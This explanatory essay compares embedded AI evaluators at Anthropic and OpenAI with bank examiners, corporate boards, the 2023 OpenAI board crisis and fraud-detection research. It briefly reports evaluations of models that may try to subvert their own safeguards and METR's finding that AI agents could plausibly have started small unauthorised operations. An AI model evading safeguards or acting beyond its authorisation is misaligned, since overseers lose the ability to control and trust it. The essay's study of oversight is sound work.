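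Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. The following month, the company named METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

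OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. On 16 November the company announced narrower agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months and investigate whether models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities only within that run.

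Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised. He also thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work. Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly so that OpenAI's researchers can improve them. This may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to oversight. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

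| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The bank's records, by law | Employee-like, by agreement | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, by agreement |
| Publication | Findings stay confidential | METR publishes its conclusions | Apollo publishes two reports |
| Redaction | Not applicable | Anthropic can remove some non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, including evidence |
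| Power to stop | Orders, fines and limits on business | None | None |

An embedded overseer's main advantage over a visitor is hearing candid remarks from employees, and one of OpenAI's conditions restricts how Apollo can use them. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo can report from these conversations. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

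### What METR saw and what readers got

METR published its first large assessment from inside Anthropic on 5 November. The work had begun in August, before the company announced the six-person arrangement, so it is only a partial test of the new access. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

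Being inside Anthropic let METR compare the company's public risk report with the private version. In the public report, released in August, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could not have made that case nearly as well from the public report alone.

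METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative in reaching their main conclusion, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In March, by contrast, METR (2026) listed five redactions in its review of another Anthropic report and judged that none of the missing passages would have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

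Readers now have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Its main analysis of benchmark scores puts the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. From these figures alone, a reader could believe that progress had barely accelerated or that its rate had nearly tripled. METR settled on about two partly because of evidence that the reader cannot examine.

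METR's readers at least know that something is missing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Wells Fargo's directors had no warning that a line had been deleted from their presentation.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That argument is serious if one thinks AI progress is already too fast, but a company could use it to withhold almost anything important about its research. Outsiders cannot tell from the published report whether Anthropic redacted the right details.

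More disclosure to the public would not have removed all the doubt. METR, which had seen the redacted evidence, wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Because METR and Anthropic had largely the same information, giving METR more access would not have resolved this uncertainty.

Anthropic also influenced which questions METR could answer. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. A bank cannot call off an examination in this way. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so this does not show that Anthropic was hiding a bad result.

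### Is METR a meaningful check?

A month before Anthropic announced the METR team's access, the AI writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, too small and too easy to remove. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

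Unlike the Gujarati auditors, who were paid by the factories they checked, METR refuses cash from AI companies. It does accept free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. He also traces part of METR's funding, including a $10 million grant that came through the RAND Corporation, to a charity whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, but he admits he cannot prove that RAND received the money on the understanding that METR would get it. In August, METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to its *Updates*. It is now less likely to need any single donor, though the total does not show how independent the donors are.

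METR's record is the best evidence against the charge that it is simply captured. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risks from automating its research were low, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It criticised the company's use of a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. The November review was also unflattering, suggesting that Anthropic had passed a warning threshold.

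Friendship may still affect overseers who make criticism of this kind. China's hometown auditors also reported suspicious spending, but less than other auditors did, and researchers could measure the difference only because they had hundreds of cities to compare. METR has no such comparison group, and no second team has repeated its work at Anthropic to see what it missed.

METR has been unusually frank about this pressure. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, at any point before it approved the use of its private information. METR explained that its reliance on good relationships with companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly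 relevant to the main assessment. One would expect such omissions from an overseer that needs companies to invite it back. METR still stands by its conclusions, including that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations.

The complaint about size is easier to assess. METR had about 35 employees, by Gyges's account, and Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took a little over half a year of one person's time, which was enough to investigate one question with the company's help but far too little to monitor the company generally. More staff would solve this problem but would not affect Anthropic's right to end the arrangement.

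Gyges thinks this makes the comparison with bank supervisors dishonest, because a bank cannot opt out and its regulators can have people sent to prison. He is right about the legal powers, but he is comparing METR with bank supervision as it should work. Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank could not throw their examiners out, yet the examiners at Wells Fargo accepted a weak explanation and those at Silicon Valley Bank acted too late. An evaluator who can publish may have an advantage over them, because others can act on published findings.

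That advantage shrinks as more is redacted. Before the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She reasons that outsiders could then judge the evaluators too, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. She also doubts that evaluators can do much "verifying" yet, because companies' safety claims are too vague and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She thinks the evaluators' main task is to produce evidence, so withholding it is especially harmful.

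Someone with legal powers could get around the redactions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Legislators could then read the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors, though they would need help to interpret it.

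Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing AI. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the power to delay a training run or a release.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter in September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calling for more protection for evaluators. The signatories want several evaluation organisations in each company, funding that continues after an unwelcome finding, protection from retaliatory lawsuits and a time limit on redaction. They also want evaluators to be able to speak to a company's board promptly and without anyone filtering what they say. Evaluators would have no veto, but they could take their findings to people who can dismiss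 the chief executive.

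## Can a board check the executive it depends on for information?

Unlike METR and Apollo, a board of directors can dismiss the chief executive. But directors get much of their information from that executive, and a dismissal lasts only if staff, investors and business partners accept it. OpenAI's board ran into both difficulties in 2023, and a trial in 2026 made public sworn testimony from several of those involved.

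### Why an executive might tell a tough board less

Directors advise and monitor the chief executive, and they do both jobs better when they are well informed. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) shows how the two jobs can conflict. In its model, the executive welcomes advice because it makes the company more valuable and leaves the decision with him. He dislikes monitoring, which here means that the board tries to impose its own choice of project. Telling the board what he knows about the options improves its advice but also makes it more likely to overrule him.

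Shareholders first choose how independent the board is. The executive then learns something about a major decision and either shares it with the board or withholds it. The board does its own research and decides how hard to monitor. Independent boards monitor harder, because inside directors' careers depend on the executive. If the monitoring succeeds, the board picks the project; otherwise the executive does, with the board's advice.

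Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping control is worth 10 to the executive, well-informed advice adds 3, and he gets nothing if the board overrules him. Suppose also that any board is three times as likely to overrule him once he has told it what he knows.

| Board | Chance of overruling him if he stays silent | Chance if he tells | Silence is worth | Telling is worth | He |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
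| Friendly | 5% | 15% | 9.5 | 11.05 | tells |
| Moderate | 10% | 30% | 9.0 | 9.1 | tells |
| Tough | 20% | 60% | 8.0 | 5.2 | stays silent |

The tough board overrules the executive 20% of the time with little information, while the moderate board has his information and overrules him 30% of the time. Shareholders who replace the moderate board with the tough one therefore get worse advice and less control over the executive.

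A board could try to punish an executive for not sharing information. Adams and Ferreira doubt this would work, because directors spend so little time at the company that they may not know what to ask for. Directors may also be unable to tell whether an executive is hiding something or has nothing to report.

The executive in this model knows more than the directors but is no cleverer. If the directors can learn the same facts without him, he has nothing to withhold, and a tough board no longer has this drawback. The drawback also disappears when one body advises and another monitors, which is how Adams and Ferreira interpret the separate management and supervisory boards of some European countries.

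### When the law put more outsiders on boards

Companies choose their own boards, which makes the theory hard to test. A company that is doing badly may appoint independent (or "outside") directors to reassure its shareholders, and a researcher could then blame those directors for the bad results. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the law that created the PCAOB, and new stock exchange rules forced many companies to appoint more outside directors, so researchers could study board changes that the companies had not chosen.

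Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used these forced changes to estimate how outsiders affect a company's performance. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and got worse where this was hard. To measure how hard it was, they used stock analysts' forecasts of each company's earnings. If few analysts followed a company, or if their forecasts disagreed or turned out wrong, an outside director would probably struggle to understand the company too.

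A 2007 draft by Duchin and colleagues covers 2,897 companies. In 2000, 36% of them did not meet the law's later requirement that only independent directors sit on the audit committee. The draft estimates what happened by 2005 when the share of outsiders on a board rose by ten percentage points.

| Measure | Companies that are easy to learn about | Companies that are hard to learn about |
|---|---|---|
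| Return on assets | up 2.9 points | down 3.9 points |
| Market value relative to assets | up 19% | down 31% |
| Stock return over the period | up 88 points | down 69 points |

Across all companies the effects roughly cancelled out, which may be why earlier studies had found no clear link between outside directors and performance.

The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. The average board had ten members, so a rise of ten percentage points means one more outsider, and one director is very unlikely to have added 88 points to a company's stock return. Something else probably contributed. The draft's equation has no separate term for how hard a company is to learn about. Boards were adding outsiders almost everywhere in those years, so if companies that were hard to learn about did badly for some unrelated reason, their poor returns could appear in the results as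 an effect of the new directors.

The method also assumes that the companies forced to change differed from the rest only in their boards. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, object that these companies had chosen boards without an independent majority, and probably differed in other ways that led to that choice. Wintoki and Xi (2019) found that companies met the rules partly by appointing outside directors with social connections to their executives, so not all the new directors were very distant from management.

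Even if the estimates are right, they fit two explanations. Outsiders may make poor decisions at a complicated company because they don't understand it, or because its executive tells a more independent board less. Adams and Ferreira propose the second explanation, but the data don't record what executives told their boards.

### Boards that spend their time monitoring

The new rules also gave directors more monitoring to do. In a sample of 40 large US companies, the audit, pay and nominating committees met 12 times in 2000 and 19 times in 2011, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*. *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2010) calls a board monitoring-intensive if most of its independent directors sit on at least two of these three committees. The share of S&P 1500 companies with such boards rose from 48% in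 2000 to 65% in 2004.

Faleye and colleagues studied companies in this index from 1998 to 2006 and found that monitoring-intensive boards monitored better. They were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results, they overpaid executives less, and their companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. But these companies also made worse acquisitions, took longer to complete them and innovated less, as measured by research spending and patent quality. Their market value was significantly lower relative to their assets. The losses were greatest at companies that most needed advice.

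One would expect this pattern if executives told strict boards less. Directors can judge pay, reported profits and the share price without much help from the executive, but to judge an acquisition they need to know what he knows. Other explanations are possible. A director who sits on two or three busy committees has less time to give advice. Faleye and colleagues emphasise that an executive who doubts the board's support will avoid risky projects, which would reduce innovation even if he told the directors everything.

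Causation could also run the other way, because a company that has lost value or run out of good ideas may then watch its managers more closely. The study is therefore better evidence that strict monitoring and weak advice occur together than that one causes the other, and it is little help in deciding how strict a particular board should be.

### Enron's directors and the warnings they had

A friendly board may hear more and still not act on it. The US energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after using partnerships outside its accounts to hide debts and losses. Its directors said managers had misled them. But *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, put much of the blame on the directors and found that they had "knowingly allowed Enron to engage in high risk accounting practices".

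In February 1999 Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, told the board's audit committee that some of the company's accounting was high-risk. Robert Jaedicke, the committee's chairman, was an accounting professor and a former dean of Stanford's business school, so he was well qualified to ask what that meant. Later that year the board allowed Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to run private partnerships that did business with Enron, which meant he would profit from deals in which his employer was the other party.

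In October 2000 the directors decided to look into what Fastow earned from the partnerships. The chairman of the compensation committee asked an Enron manager for the outside income of all senior officers, to avoid singling out Fastow. She did not provide it, and he let the matter drop. A year later, after newspapers wrote about the partnerships, the directors learned that Fastow had made $45 million from them.

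Although the subcommittee was writing with hindsight and Fastow did conceal a good deal, the directors knew about the conflict of interest because they had approved it, and they knew they had not received the figures. The subcommittee also found that financial ties to Enron had compromised some directors' independence. An executive may have little reason to hide things from a board like this one, but his openness does not help shareholders if the directors do not act on what he tells them.

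### What OpenAI's directors said they were not told

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's directors had to put its mission of making AI benefit humanity ahead of investors' profits. In November 2023, three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three directors from outside the company were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

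Much of the sworn evidence about this board comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018 and later started a competitor. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the charity's purpose to enrich insiders. His lawyers wanted to present Altman as dishonest, and chose their witnesses and questions accordingly.

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release, in November 2022, from screenshots on Twitter, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported for The Verge. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She came to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee him. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*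 (2026). Zilis has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies, but Toner has no comparable tie to him.

McCauley described repeated crises that she attributed to Altman's behaviour. In testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner had said publicly in 2024 that Altman did not tell the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman testified that his ownership was only temporary and that he never received any money from the fund.

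These accounts, if true, only partly fit the theory of friendly boards. In an earlier deposition, extracts of which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, Sutskever said that removing Altman had not been feasible until the board's membership changed. Mowshowitz writes that most directors had been friendly with Altman before then. ChatGPT was released before the changes, so the board that missed the release was a friendly one.

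In Adams and Ferreira's model, the executive confides in a friendly board because he wants its advice. If advice were worth nothing to the executive in the table above, he would stay silent with all three boards. Altman may have seen little to gain from consulting the directors. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI thought ChatGPT's release important enough to mention, since the company launched it as a research preview and its success came as a surprise.

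### Sutskever's document and Murati's information

In Adams and Ferreira's model, the board can get the information it needs only from the executive. OpenAI's directors had another source, Sutskever, who took his concerns to Toner. She described this as the starting point for Altman's dismissal. At the board's request, Sutskever wrote a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. The memo was 52 pages long, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year.

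Much of the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The blogger ppb1701 wrote in *Disappearing Emails* that it relied almost entirely on her unverified claims. The deposition shows this for at least one item, the memo's claim that Altman had pitted Murati against Daniela Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who later co-founded Anthropic. When a lawyer asked Sutskever who had told him this, he named Murati.

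Murati's testimony supported some of the criticism. She said Altman told one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and was at times deceptive. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she also said he had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. If her account is accurate, Murati, who was Altman's deputy, had the same trouble getting reliable information from him as the directors did.

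Sutskever and Murati made similar complaints, but Sutskever was partly repeating what Murati had told him, so the directors had fewer independent witnesses than the length of the memo suggested. Some claims would have been fairly easy to check with their source. For example, the directors could have asked OpenAI's lawyers what they had said about the safety board.

Murati, whose information helped to bring about Altman's dismissal, testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. But Sutskever said that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". The directors may have expected her support because of those discussions, and they made her interim chief executive.

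### The dismissal and the return

On Friday, 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and gave no examples. According to McCauley, the directors then heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the directors resigned. Sutskever also signed, and testified that he changed sides to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for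 Altman to return, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

Altman disputes the reason for his dismissal. He testified that there had been miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, but would not concede that the board had fired him for lying. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal".

Bret Taylor, who became chair as part of the agreement, contradicted the former directors in his testimony, according to The Slop's *Altman takes the stand, calls Musk's departure a morale boost*. Taylor can speak about how Altman has dealt with the new board, but he was not a director during the disputed events. Both accounts could be true. Altman had agreed to return only if the old board left and the new one "would work with me", as he put it in testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice. An executive who helps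 choose his overseers may well tell them more, as Adams and Ferreira's theory predicts.

The trial did not settle who was right. On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. Even a ruling on the merits would have concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity, and might not have decided whether Altman misled his directors.

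### Why the power to dismiss was not enough

Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman, which Aghion and Tirole call formal authority. But the dismissal could last only if other people kept working with the company the board controlled. Most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, who could leave. California, where they worked, does not enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. The dismissal also put in doubt a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion and from which many employees stood to make money.

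Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied demanding Altman's return. He testified that Microsoft had asked the board for clarity and made contingency plans to hire Altman and other staff. Microsoft did not need to demand anything, because its offer made it easier for seven hundred people to leave together for a new employer with enough computing power to continue the same work.

If the directors had held firm, they might have kept control of a nearly empty company while its former staff built the same systems at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no say. Reuters reports that they also met Anthropic to discuss a merger, but no deal followed. Giving in at least kept the staff under a nonprofit board, though a different one. Volkswagen's regulators were in a much stronger position when they withheld certification of its 2016 diesels, because no one else could give the company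 permission to sell the cars.

The failed dismissal may have left OpenAI's board weaker than before. The two directors most outspoken about Altman's candour lost their seats, and any future board knows that staff have reversed a dismissal once. Altman now runs both the nonprofit and the business it oversees, so Musk's lawyer asked him whether he could fire himself. Altman said, "I have no present intent of doing so." The question was a little unfair, since the board would make that decision, not Altman alone.

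### What preparation might have changed

The directors do not seem to have expected a revolt. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not thought employees would feel strongly either way. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. In its March 2024 summary of the findings, OpenAI said that the old board had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company, and had acted without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI did not publish the review itself. Zilis testified that she was deeply concerned that the public never learned what had happened.

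Gathering better evidence would have been the easiest improvement. Lawyers working for the outside directors could have interviewed Murati on the record, checked her claims against company documents and separated what witnesses had seen from what they had heard. The directors would then have had examples to give employees and Microsoft. Murati herself said that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to Robertson and colleagues, and Nadella testified that nobody gave him a clear reason for the dismissal.

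Mowshowitz argues that the dismissal would have worked if those behind it had explained their reasons from the start. That is plausible for some employees, but staff with money at stake and a job offer from Microsoft might have left anyway, and some would have read the examples as ordinary office politics. To persuade them, the directors would probably have needed Murati's public support, and they could have found out beforehand that they did not have it.

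Asking her would also have been risky, because anyone the directors consulted could have warned Altman, who might have rallied the staff before the vote. Sutskever said he had kept the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. A board in this position must either act on thin support or lose the element of surprise. OpenAI's directors chose surprise, which got them through the vote but helped them little in the days that followed.

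The board could have made some preparations without secrecy. Years earlier, it could have required written notice of every major product release and of any financial interest its executives held in related companies. Adams and Ferreira's objection that directors do not know what to ask for is weaker here, because directors can ask about product releases without inside knowledge. A breach of these rules would also have been easier to prove than a lack of candour. The board could also have hired its own staff and arranged to hear regularly from the company's lawyers and safety teams without Altman present, so that it did not rely mainly on a worried executive coming forward.

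The directors could also have tried something milder than dismissal, such as appointing an independent chair, commissioning an inquiry, or giving Altman specific conditions and a deadline. He might have complied just enough to keep his job, and the directors might have lost their narrow majority while they waited. But employees would have found it harder to call an inquiry a coup, and the board would have learned how much support it had before resorting to dismissal.

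## Who actually discovers the deception?

OpenAI's directors got much of their case against Altman from two of his colleagues, not from any check of their own. Corporate fraud also tends to be exposed by people whose job isn't to look for it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, *Journal of Finance*, 2010) traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the cases not exposed by a company's own management or board, auditors exposed only about one in ten and the SEC about one in fifteen.

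### Finding the first person to speak

Dyck and colleagues started with shareholder lawsuits, because American law firms sue almost automatically when a large company's share price collapses. They took 2,171 suits and kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. They removed cases that judges had dismissed, cases that settled for less than $3 million and some others that seemed unfounded. Nearly all the remaining companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the frauds are alleged.

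For "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?", Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who had set events in motion. Often it was not the person who became famous for exposing the fraud. Sherron Watkins is widely known as the Enron whistleblower, but they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. A year later they classified every case again without looking at their first answers. Share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the disclosures they had picked, which suggests that investors had not already known about the frauds.

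Management or the board revealed 64 of the frauds, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Stock analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
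| Journalists | 20 | 13% | 23% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| SEC | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

Short sellers profit from bad news because they borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Only five openly exposed a fraud. Dyck and colleagues added 17 cases in which bets against the company had risen unusually before the news broke, so the short-seller row is partly guesswork. The figure for employees is probably too low, because if an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the journalist would get the credit.

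Employees have the advantage of learning about a fraud through their ordinary work, without extra effort. Only employees and auditors got most of their information from inside the company. Analysts and short sellers mainly worked from public documents, which the SEC could also have read.

Auditors had access to companies' books but little incentive to report fraud. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client by the end of that year or soon after, compared with about 15% of auditors when another outsider exposed it. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, the auditors' share of discoveries rose from 6% to 24%. That fits the experiment in Gujarat, where auditors reported more honestly once the factories no longer chose them. But the law also changed several other things, and auditors had just seen Enron's auditor, Arthur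 Andersen, collapse after missing a fraud.

### Tips about colleagues

Employees matter even more in frauds against the employer. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of these frauds, internal audits 15% and external audits about 2%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and suppliers provided much of the rest. Employee tips therefore uncovered roughly a quarter of the frauds.

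Most of the frauds in the ACFE's report are thefts or bribes that the employer would want to know about, whereas the companies in the earlier sample were themselves accused of deceiving investors. Reporting a colleague's theft to a supervisor is much safer than publicly accusing the chief executive of lying, so the higher share in the ACFE's report does not mean that employees have become braver since 2004.

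The ACFE's method also limits what its figures can show. The ACFE asked its certified examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, and it accepted only completed investigations in which they were reasonably sure who did it. Fewer than a quarter of the roughly 10,300 responses were usable. The sample therefore leaves out undetected frauds, those with no identified culprit, and most small ones. Organisations with a formal reporting channel lost less per fraud and found it sooner, after a median of 11 months instead of 17, but they may also be better run in other ways.

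Tips also exposed fraud later than surveillance or monitoring did, typically after 12 months rather than six. Owners and executives, who had the most power to do damage, also went undetected longer. Their frauds lasted 23 months, compared with eight for those by ordinary employees.

### The frauds nobody finds

Both studies count only frauds that somebody discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how many stay hidden. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After the Enron scandal, all of these companies needed new auditors, who had a strong reason to look for whatever Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers were also searching the same companies for similar frauds.

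Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their estimate assumes that both groups had been committing fraud equally often and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. The share of former Andersen clients with exposed fraud is then the true rate of fraud in both groups. Dividing the share of other companies with exposed fraud by that rate gives the normal detection rate.

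The results imply that about 14.4% of Andersen's former clients had to correct accounting errors too serious to be clerical slips, compared with 4.9% of other companies, which gives a detection rate of 34%. For securities frauds that auditors helped to expose, the shares were about 2.0% and 0.6%, which gives a rate of 29%. Combining the two measures gives 33%, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%.

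In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.39% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that by 0.332, the share of frauds that came to light, gives 10.2% of companies committing fraud. Out of 1,000 companies, about 102 were committing fraud, of which 34 were eventually caught and 68 were not.

Dyck and colleagues found little evidence that the gap arose partly because Andersen was a bad auditor whose clients committed more fraud. In the years before the collapse, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of actual or likely fraud. From 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had passed, there was again no statistically clear difference between the groups. These results are fairly reassuring evidence that the gap reflects better detection, but the 29% figure rests on only 21 fraud cases, seven of them at former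 Andersen clients.

They call their 10% a lower bound because the new auditors surely missed something, but that is a little too confident. They directly measured a detection rate of 47% for securities fraud in general, which would put the total at 7.2%. They prefer a rate of 33%, which gives the 10%, because an auditor has little chance of discovering, say, that an auction house has been fixing prices, so the extra scrutiny would have missed many such cases. That argument is sensible, but the 10% estimate depends heavily on it. A nervous new auditor may also correct judgements that Andersen had made in good faith, which would make hidden misconduct look more common than it was.

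In the inspection game, even a one-in-three chance of being caught deters fraud if the penalty is more than twice the gain. The table of discoverers covers only the frauds that came to light, so an overseer can't use it to work out who would have been best placed to find the other two thirds.

### Six complaints about Bernard Madoff

The SEC sometimes missed frauds it had been told about. Bernard Madoff, a New York stockbroker and former chairman of the Nasdaq exchange, ran a Ponzi scheme, using some clients' deposits to pay other clients' withdrawals. He confessed in December 2008, after the financial crisis had led too many clients to ask for their money back. Their statements showed a total of about $65 billion, most of which had never existed. The SEC had received six complaints about his business since 1992, according to JURIST's *SEC inspector general report details Madoff investigation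 errors* (2009).

The most detailed warnings about Madoff came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston whose employer had asked him to match Madoff's results. Without inside information, he worked out that returns so steady were close to impossible, and that Madoff's supposed strategy would have required more options contracts than the exchange had outstanding. He first wrote to the SEC in 2000, and in 2005 he sent it a long list of warning signs.

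The SEC examined Madoff's business three times and investigated it twice, but never established whether he was making any trades. He had gone perhaps 13 years without making any of the trades he claimed, according to ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says*. One team of examiners drafted a letter asking an outside body for trading data, but didn't send it because reviewing the data would take too long. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the depository that holds shares for American brokers. He later said he had expected to be caught within days, but nobody checked the account.

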